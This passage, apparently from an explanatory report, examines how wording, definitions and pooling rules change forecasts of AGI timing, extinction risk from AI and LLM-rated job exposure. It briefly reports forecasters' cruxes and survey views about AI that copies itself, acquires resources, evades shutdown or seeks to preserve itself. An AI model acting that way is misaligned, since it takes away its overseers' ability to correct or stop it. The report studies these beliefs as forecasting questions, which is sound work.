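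The panel's 2050 is also later than it looks, because it assumes that the milestone happens before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, the conditional chance has to reach

$$\frac{50\%}{80\%} = 62.5\%.$$

The experts' conditional forecast is 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so it passes 62.5 per cent in about 2057. The institute's heading omits the condition, giving "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A footnote also describes the milestone differently, as AI that exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

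If a question asks when most panel members will agree, somebody can eventually check the answer, but the forecast date includes any delay between the technology's arrival and its recognition. Questions about agreement are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute asked what share of its panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert said 23 per cent. The institute first presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after critics objected. An expert could answer 23 per cent while being certain that most of the panel would not choose the rapid scenario.

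Definitions do not explain the whole gap between the two groups. In November the AI Futures Project's forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone seems at least as demanding as the panel's, yet the panel's median answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039. The project made its forecast six months later and assumed no deliberate slowdown, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap.

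### Four questions about extinction

Wording also affects the probabilities people give. Each respondent in the 2023 survey answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact wording and the averages. Almost everyone also divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the table, "extinction" is short for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

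| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad", as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

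The second question is narrower than the first because it covers only extinction caused by losing control of AI. People could also use AI that they control to build a weapon that kills everyone. A consistent person would therefore never give a higher answer to the second question than to the first. Yet the median answer was twice as high in the group that saw the second question.

The doubling of the median from 5 to 10 per cent exaggerates the effect of the wording, because people answer in round numbers. Under the first wording, 47 per cent of respondents said 10 per cent or more, so the median was 5 per cent. Under the second, 51 per cent did, and that shift of four percentage points was enough to move the median to 10 per cent. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose by only a fifth.

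The rise in the mean is still probably real. With groups of this size and answers this spread out, chance would typically produce a gap of about one percentage point, but the actual gap is 3.2 points. Naming a cause may make extinction easier to imagine, which could lead people to commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story to be more likely than a general event that includes it. Some respondents may also have read the question quickly and estimated how likely humans are to lose control, with or without extinction.

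The first question had no end date, and adding a deadline of 100 years made little difference to the answers. The median stayed at 5 per cent and the mean fell from 16.2 to 14.4 per cent. Either most respondents expect the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

The fourth question has the lowest mean, although it should arguably have the highest, because it assumes that machines able to do every task will exist and because "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction. One likely reason is the format. People who must divide 100 per cent among five outcomes have to leave room for the good and neutral ones, whereas people asked only about extinction may not think of them. The median is again 5 per cent, so the format seems to affect mainly the people who give high answers.

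All of these effects are modest. Whatever the wording, the median is 5 or 10 per cent and the mean is between 9 and 20 per cent. Grace and colleagues reasonably conclude that many AI researchers saw a substantial risk in 2023, although all four questions asked for a percentage.

### From 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts'. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger recalls wondering whether the organisers had learned anything by recruiting specialists.

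They then surveyed the same sample again, using a different format. They first listed about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then they asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Shown examples and asked for "1 in X" | Ratio |
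|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A 2 per cent risk of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. A government that took the first figure seriously would spend enormous sums on prevention, but if it believed the second, it would put more urgent problems first.

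The obvious explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to whatever numbers they have in mind. Here it could push estimates up or down. A request for a percentage suggests a whole number between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1 or 2 without meaning 1 in 100 or 1 in 50. If the question comes with a list that includes lightning and presidents, the same person may think of much smaller probabilities and answer one in several million. Neither answer necessarily reflects what the person believed before seeing the question.

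A follow-up supports this. The researchers removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that was left. As Karger says, such people may be badly calibrated, or they may just mean that the risk is very low. If they mean "as low as your scale goes", their answer depends on the lowest probability the researchers put on the list.

People can also give high numbers to express a feeling. Karger recalls an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said that she had to be an optimist, and gave an estimate of about 15 per cent. That is five times the median AI expert's estimate in the tournament and about 40 times the median superforecaster's.

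The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Research on risk communication suggests that the form matters somewhat. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5 per cent". Someone expressing a given level of worry would therefore choose a lower probability in the "1 in X" form. People also sometimes mistake a larger X for a larger risk, so a few respondents may have written a huge number to show how worried they were. But these findings concern how people read probabilities, not how they produce them, and they don't suggest an effect anywhere near 600,000-fold.

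Separating the effect of the list of rare events from the effect of the answer format would take four groups. Two would see the list and two would not, and in each pair one group would answer in percentages and the other in "1 in X". Replacing the rare events with common ones, such as rolling a five with a die, would also test whether the list can push answers up.

The smaller figures are not necessarily people's true beliefs. Mammal species typically last around a million years, which implies an extinction risk of very roughly 1 in 13,000 over 78 years from natural causes alone. Humans live on every continent and may be much harder to wipe out than other mammals. But 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower, even though that estimate is supposed to include nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI.

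The public's sense of how much of the extinction risk comes from AI was fairly stable when the answer format changed, although its estimate of the total risk was not. The median for extinction by AI was 40 per cent of the median for extinction from any cause when people answered in percentages, and 50 per cent when they answered in the "1 in X" form. This is a reason to trust comparisons between risks more than estimates of their size, at least from people who rarely think about small probabilities.

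### Would experts' answers change as much?

As of Karger's 2024 interview, nobody had tried the "1 in X" format on the tournament's experts or superforecasters. There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect on them. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on the tournament announcement in a personal capacity, pointed out that most experts already had considered views on these risks and that superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The institute later found that both groups were also more accurate than educated members of the public on the tournament's short-term questions.

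The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was equivalent to 1 in a million, so being asked for percentages did not stop them from going far below 1 per cent.

An effect like the one in the public survey is less certain among AI researchers. Grace and colleagues accept that it might apply to their respondents, though they expect technical training to reduce it. They also observe that respondents who had thought more about the risks gave a median answer of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little. If familiarity with unlikely events lowered people's estimates, one would expect the first group to give lower answers. But people who worry about AI are also more likely to think about it, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a list of rare events would do.

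Even a much weaker effect could reverse the tournament's best-known disagreement if the AI experts answered in "1 in X" and the superforecasters in percentages. If the new format lowered the experts' estimate only tenfold, their median for extinction by 2100 would fall from 3 to 0.3 per cent, below the superforecasters' present figure.

Researchers can't check extinction forecasts against an outcome, but they can test question formats on small probabilities that are already known. Karger demonstrated this on Luisa Rodriguez during the interview. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the reference event made her estimate higher and far more accurate. However, this was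 one guess by one person, and the reference was a similar kind of death. Extinction has no equally good comparison.

Karger also described a larger experiment along these lines, led by Pavel Atanasov. After a few hundred participants, some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, though Karger warned that the result might not hold up. A commenter on the institute's plan to *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggested using such tests to recalculate the tournament's results, either excluding people who handle small probabilities badly or giving them less weight. That would show whether the gap between low and high forecasts of extinction comes entirely from different views about AI or partly from different skill with small numbers.

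Until someone runs such tests on experts, the public's figures are best treated as a warning only about polls of the public. If a poll finds that ordinary people put the risk of extinction from AI at 2 per cent, that is almost no evidence that they believe it, and it means little if experts give a similar number.

Asking AI researchers about occupations instead of tasks raises their expected wait from 24 to 93 years, a factor of 3.9. Asking them for a probability instead of a year doubles the expected wait, from 17 to 34 years. Naming loss of control as the cause of extinction doubles the median probability, from 5% to 10%, but multiplies the mean by only 1.2. Showing the public a list of rare events and asking for an answer in the form "1 in X" lowers their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000, or 2 percentage points.

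## Does the disagreement disappear when definitions match?

Matching definitions removes only part of the disagreement. When three AI models applied the same test to the same tasks, their ratings of the average job's exposure to AI differed 3.6-fold. Two groups of people shared one definition of existential catastrophe, but their estimates of its probability still differed more than 160-fold after eight weeks of discussion. The models may differ largely because the test leaves some words open to interpretation, while the two groups seem to disagree mostly about what will happen.

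### The same tasks, rated by three AI models

Many researchers now have AI models label tasks. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested how much the choice of model matters. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 the same tasks and the halving test from *GPTs are GPTs*, so that only the model varied.

Mean exposure ranged from 14 to 51 per cent. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), the models agreed on only 57 to 73 per cent of the labels. Estimates for some occupations varied widely. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10 per cent exposed in the original study, while GPT-5 rated them just over 50 per cent exposed and Claude 80 per cent.

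Accounts of the study differ on what its figures measure. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives 14 to 51 per cent as the share of the average job's tasks, and 3 to 51 per cent as the share of occupations at high risk. But in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin herself describes 14 to 51 per cent as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". Northwestern's version is almost certainly right, because the working paper's abstract reports a 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure, which matches 51 divided by 14.

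Much of the gap looks like a difference in strictness. According to the Financial Times, Gemini gave the lowest ratings and Claude the highest. They gave different labels to at most 43 of every 100 tasks. A single label can change a task's score by at most one, so a 37-point gap between the averages means that Claude gave the higher rating on at least 37 of those tasks, if all tasks count equally. Yin also says that the models' rankings of jobs barely correlate. A difference in strictness can produce that too, because a very strict rater gives many occupations scores near zero and hardly distinguishes between them.

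The choice of model also changes estimates of how AI has affected employment. In Yin and colleagues' comparison of workers before and after the arrival of chatbots, the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model had rated the tasks. Across counties, the estimate was a statistically significant fall in employment with one model's ratings and an insignificant rise with another's. In her article for IZA World of Labor, Yin writes that one model's scores predicted job losses and another's predicted gains. That overstates the contrast, because an insignificant rise is compatible with no effect or even a small loss. Still, a researcher could find job losses or fail to find them depending on which model they chose.

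Cut-offs make such differences look even larger. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compares nine AI raters of British jobs. Their mean exposure scores range only from 0.29 to 0.46, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranges from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent. Because the study found the score levels unreliable, it uses the scores only to rank jobs by exposure.

Some tests produce much better agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* estimates how feasible it would be to train AI to do a task by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Three models' scores for occupations correlated at about 0.97 and averaged 29, 29 and 33 out of 100. For *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models rated work described in Chinese job advertisements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single model was 0.92 for manual skill, 0.81 for exposure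 to language models and 0.57 for the vaguer quality of "human complementarity". Raters seem to agree more when it is clearer what they should look for. They could still all be wrong, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

Measures that define automation differently agree far less. Epoch AI reviewed the literature up to 2023 and compared several such measures across occupations. One links progress on AI tests to the abilities that jobs require, another uses crowdsourced ratings of how well work activities suit machine learning, and another matches the wording of patents to descriptions of tasks. In the most closely correlated pair of AI measures, one explained only 8 per cent of the variance in the other, compared with 94 per cent for a correlation of 0.97. The other AI measures were uncorrelated. These older measures also used different data, so not all of the contrast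 comes from definitions. Still, a shared definition probably helps researchers agree on which jobs are more exposed than others, though Yin's weak correlations show that it doesn't guarantee agreement.

### Whose use of AI counts?

Estimates can also differ when researchers replace ratings with records of what people use AI for, because the result depends on which records they choose. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Burhan Ogut changed only the source of the usage data. With the earliest data from Claude's consumer service, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another had a 0.12 percentage point larger fall in employment, compared with 0.22 points using data from fourteen months later. Data from business customers who used the same model gave a small, statistically insignificant rise.

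The sources probably disagree because each covers different people. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 per cent of US employment but 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business ones. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 per cent of employment but 0.7 per cent of conversations.

Yin and Ogut then reweighted the data so that each occupation counted in proportion to its share of the workforce. The estimated effect on employment shrank by 93 per cent for a measure based on Claude and by 42 per cent for one based on Microsoft's Copilot. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries near the top of the list of most exposed occupations. If a government divided a $10 billion retraining fund according to the original ranking, 39 per cent of the money would go to occupations not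 classed as exposed under the reweighted ranking.

All these measures are called exposure, but some describe the users of a particular product and others describe the whole workforce. They therefore measure different quantities, and a researcher can remove part of the difference by specifying the population and reweighting. Reweighting cannot correct for which tasks people in each occupation bring to the chatbot, or for errors in matching conversations to tasks. Yin and Ogut cite one such error, in which software assigned more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations to the task "edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6 per cent of workers are in occupations that include it.

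Asking workers directly avoids that error. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative US survey and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in AI use across occupations and tasks. Within most occupations, fewer than half of the workers use AI. People who agree on the exposure scores could therefore still disagree about how many workers use AI and what happens to their jobs.

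### The gap that survived the tournament

Everyone in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the same precisely worded events, yet after four months the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups have so far underestimated AI on the tournament's short-term questions, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

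| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters were closer on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance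 could easily explain.

The AI questions are more useful for judging AI risk than the two groups' near-equal overall accuracy, which averages the experts' better forecasts about AI with their worse ones about hydrogen. The experts gave each of the four AI results a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did, so each result should shift an undecided person's odds towards the experts' view of AI progress by that factor. If the results were independent, the combined factor would be about 65. But all four stem from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the true factor is probably much closer to that of a single result.

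Even a large factor would support only the experts' view of how fast AI improves. People can agree about the speed and still disagree about whether AI will kill nearly everyone. Even when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' median probability of extinction was six times the superforecasters'. The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

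A more basic problem is that short-term accuracy on questions where little changes is weak evidence about a risk that depends on a sudden change. A simple rule of predicting no change did better than individual forecasters, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The same rule would correctly predict no extinction every year until extinction happened.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. Leaving the judgement to one person gets around the lack of an agreed definition of AGI, but it means forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology.

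### Eight weeks of arguing about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its project in April and May 2023 to find out why sceptical and concerned participants disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned group was made up of eleven experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups overstates the disagreement among experts in general.

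Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 per cent and the concerned group at 25 per cent. By the end, their estimates were 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. Many participants said that something other than the arguments they had heard changed their minds.

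Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger considers whether people who spent 1,000 hours on the question would have agreed, and says he sees no evidence that they would have.

The groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. Most of these were about events by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this about 1 per cent likely. They said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a tenfold increase that would still leave them far below 20 per cent. If no such finding appeared by 2030, the concerned group would worry less. The institute expected the answer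 to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points on average.

Other common questions in debates about AI, such as its effect on the economy in the next few years, were weaker cruxes. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were mostly about whether researchers can make AI pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. One crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

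The institute found that several disagreements about the world lay behind the numbers. The groups differed on how soon AI will far surpass people in every field, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They also started from different precedents. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Defining catastrophe more precisely would not settle which precedent fits AI better.

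### Is the dispute about timing?

The two groups were much closer on the broader set of bad outcomes over 1,000 years, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Karger takes this to mean that both groups are worried about AI but disagree about when it will become dangerous. Other answers support his interpretation. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics also spread their probability of a bad outcome more evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100.

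However, the broad question may hide a disagreement about what will happen. Here are invented forecasts from two people that match the groups' totals.

| Outcome over 1,000 years | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.1% |
| Extinction or permanent collapse later | 15% | 1.9% |
| Large fall in population or wellbeing, but no extinction or collapse | 5% | 28% |
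| Total | 40% | 30% |

These two people give similar totals, but the first thinks extinction or collapse is more than 17 times as likely as the second does, over any period. If they disagreed only about timing, most of the sceptic's 30 per cent would be in the second row. Asking them also about extinction or collapse alone over 1,000 years, and about the broad set of outcomes by 2100, would separate these possibilities.

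The answers about dates make it likely that timing is part of the dispute, but the dispute is still not about definitions, because 20 and 0.12 per cent are answers to the same question with the same deadline. Similarly, two weather forecasters can disagree about rain tomorrow even if both are nearly certain that it will rain this year.

How much the timing matters depends on the decision. Luisa Rodriguez suggests in the interview that both views call for many of the same precautions, but with different urgency. Many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. A 0.12 per cent chance of extinction means nearly ten million expected deaths. But a government deciding whether to slow AI down this decade would want to know which group is right about this century.

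### Tools and agents

For the 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he contacted, to look for the beliefs behind such disagreements. He gave them all the same definition of AGI: AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control. They tend to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

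| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so their column is a rough guide at best. But answers to the first three statements, which are about what AI will be like and when it will arrive, differ widely even though everyone had the same definition of AGI.

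Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the experts who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent thought that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. Experts who knew about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. That correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

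The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks. Field had participants read a short article, in most cases one warning about the dangers of technology, and their views hardly changed. Unfamiliarity may explain some experts' views, but it evidently doesn't explain those of the sceptics in the institute's project, who remained sceptical after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject, even though they could explain the concerned group's case.

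Respondents can interpret the same survey wording differently. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be serious and still be exaggerated. But "overstated" leaves open whose claims are meant, so one respondent may have been thinking of newspaper headlines and another of a colleague's estimate.

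### What a shared text leaves open

The same objection applies to every study that fixes a definition, because people and AI models still have to interpret the words. Yin makes this argument about exposure, and thinks the models' disagreement may reflect real uncertainty about what the term means, which better models would not remove.

Two raters could agree about everything AI can do and still disagree about whether a task meets the requirement that AI halve the time it takes at equal quality. Suppose an accountant needs ten hours to prepare a complicated tax return and AI can draft it in one. If equal quality means a return that the client accepts, checking may take three hours, and the total of four meets the requirement. If it means a return with no more errors than before, checking may take six hours, and the total of seven does not. Each rater would probably apply the same standard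 to many other tasks, which would produce a one-sided gap like the one between Claude and Gemini.

A one-sided gap could also come from different assumptions about AI's abilities. One model's training data may include more evidence of what recent AI can do, so its estimates may assume a more capable system. Mouchel (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argues for giving models evidence about AI's abilities instead of relying on their unaided answers. This would reduce differences in the information behind the estimates, but would not specify how much checking is needed for equal quality. Separate estimates of drafting time and checking time would help to show where the models differ.

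Questions about risk contain ambiguous terms too. Both groups in the institute's project thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI will surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. Karger concedes that the two groups may have imagined systems of very different power. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, and others thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. The apparent agreement about powerful AI may therefore be partly the result of ambiguous wording that hid disagreement.

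"Caused by AI" is also ambiguous, because forecasters disagree about which pandemics and wars to count. The tournament included a question about extinction from any cause, which provides a rough test of how much this matters. The median answer was 6 per cent among experts in all fields and 1 per cent among superforecasters. These totals should have been similar if the superforecasters had merely attributed the same disasters to pandemics or nuclear war. Removing the question of cause reduced the ratio between the groups' medians only from about eight to six. The test is imperfect because the 6 per cent includes experts on other risks, who may be more worried about those risks.

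Changing the outcome from extinction to catastrophe reduces the ratio more. For a catastrophe from any cause that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the experts said 20 per cent and the superforecasters 9, a ratio of about two. But the gap is 11 percentage points for catastrophe and 5 for extinction, so the smaller ratio does not mean that the groups agree more about catastrophe.

Unclear wording therefore more plausibly explains the gap between AI models' exposure scores than the gap in forecasts of extinction. A rater has to decide what equal quality means thousands of times, and a slightly stricter standard can change a large share of the labels. There are far fewer ways to interpret "fewer than 5,000 humans alive in 2100". If wording alone explained the gap between 20 and 0.12 per cent, the sceptics would have to expect almost all of the catastrophes that the concerned group expects,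 but not count them as extinction. That is very unlikely, because the two groups disagree about how AI will behave and how hard humanity would be to kill.

Estimates still differ when definitions match. With the same tasks and the same test, changing the AI model multiplies mean exposure by 3.6, an increase of 37 percentage points. Switching only the source of usage data changes the size of the estimated effect on employment by a factor of up to 1.9. With shared definitions, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI is eight times the superforecasters', or 2.6 percentage points higher, and the concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe is about 170 times the sceptics', or 20 points higher. When the question covers 1,000 years and a broader set of outcomes, the concerned group's estimate is 1.3 times the sceptics', but still 10 points higher.

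## Can estimates with different definitions be compared or combined?

Readers can combine several people's answers to the same question, although the choice of averaging rule can change the result nineteenfold. No averaging rule helps when the answers are to different questions, but readers can sometimes compare them by working out whether one event includes the other or by estimating the missing step between them.

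### Three ways to combine five numbers

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of the same event at 0.0001, 0.4, 3, 10 and 50 per cent. The mean is their sum divided by five, or 12.7 per cent. The median is the middle answer, 3 per cent. The third common rule, the geometric mean of odds, first turns each probability into odds, then multiplies the odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back:

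$$o_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad \bar{o} = (o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_n)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{\bar{o}}{1+\bar{o}}.$$

The five odds are about 0.000001, 0.004, 0.031, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0067, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so people also call this rule averaging log odds, or logarithmic pooling.

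The three rules react very differently to a change in one extreme answer.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer 1,000 times lower | Highest answer 99% instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.7% | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.67% | 0.17% | 1.7% |

One careless or mischievous forecaster can't easily distort the median. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts against known answers, the median was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. But the median ignores how far away the other answers are. In the example, the two highest answers could both be 4 per cent or both 99 per cent, and the median would still be 3.

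Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the mean gives exactly the right probability in one situation, when each number describes a different possible case, only one case applies and nobody knows which. If some cases are more likely than others, the mean must be weighted accordingly. The mean is therefore the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the five forecasters has the right picture of AI but has no idea which one.

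The mean also keeps probabilities consistent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example, retold here as a horse race. Three experts watch a race between three horses, and each gives a different horse a 50 per cent chance and the other two 25 per cent. By symmetry each horse should get a third, which is what the mean gives. The geometric mean of odds gives each horse 32.5 per cent, so the three chances add up to less than 100 per cent. Rescaling them to reach 100 would make a horse's estimated chance depend on whether anyone asked about the other two.

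The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasts are combined before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose two forecasters say 10 and 50 per cent, then see evidence that triples the odds. Their forecasts become 25 and 75 per cent, with an arithmetic mean of 50. Averaging first gives 30 per cent, and tripling those odds gives 56 per cent. The geometric mean of odds gives 50 per cent in either order. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes it as the most natural rule with this property and cites studies in which it performed very well on real forecasts. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, adds that the arithmetic mean can make two events look related even if every forecaster thinks they are independent. He concludes that each rule succeeds where the other fails.

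### Why the numbers alone cannot settle the rule

Two examples from the discussion below *Average probabilities, not log odds* show that the right way to combine estimates depends on where they come from. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which is absurdly high because the tenth person is wrong. In the second, ten people estimate their chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine look at the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The ten answers are the same as in the first example, but here the tenth is the most credible.

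The correct combined probability can lie outside the range of the individual forecasts. Suppose two experts both say 25 per cent after each has seen separate evidence. If they both started at 50 per cent, each found evidence against the event, and combining their evidence lowers the probability to 10 per cent. If they both started at 10 per cent, each found evidence for the event, and the combined probability is 50 per cent. The mean, median and geometric mean of odds all give 25 per cent in both cases.

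Some researchers allow for this by multiplying the average log odds by a factor above one, which pushes the result further from 50 per cent. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved forecast scores in tournaments. A factor of 1.5 would change the result for the five numbers in the example from 0.67 per cent to 0.055 per cent. The adjustment is hard to justify for AI risk because the forecasters have mostly read the same arguments and have little separate evidence to combine.

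The geometric mean of odds calls for particular caution with human extinction because it is very sensitive to whether a sceptic writes one in a million or one in a billion. Answers that small seem to depend heavily on how the question is asked, as the public's 600,000-fold change in the "1 in X" format showed. A change of that size in only the lowest of five answers would lower the pooled odds fourteenfold but hardly move the mean. The mean is instead sensitive to high answers, and the single answer of 50 per cent supplies 10 of its 12.7 percentage points. Anyone who publishes a pooled figure should therefore give at least two of the three, along with the individual answers.

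### Forecasters who answer zero

A single forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, even if everyone else says 50 per cent. If another forecaster says 100 per cent, the mean is undefined.

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 participants in the 2022 tournament, six of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Grilo supposes they meant that the risk was astronomically low, and left their answers out.

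Leaving out answers of zero is simple, but it removes the most sceptical people and so raises the result. Suppose the lowest forecaster in the five-number example had said zero. The geometric mean of odds is 5.7 per cent without that answer, 0.67 per cent if one in a million replaces the zero, and 0.04 per cent if one in a trillion does. The result then depends largely on which replacement the person doing the calculation chooses. The mean and the median can include a zero without replacing it.

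After removing the zeros and converting the tournament forecasts to a yearly risk of extinction from AI, Grilo gets a mean of 0.12 per cent, a median of 0.013 per cent and a geometric mean of odds of 0.0055 per cent. The choice of average therefore changes the estimate by up to a factor of 22, but the forecasters differ far more. Even without the top and bottom 5 per cent of answers, the highest forecast is 489,000 times the lowest.

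### Five answers to five questions

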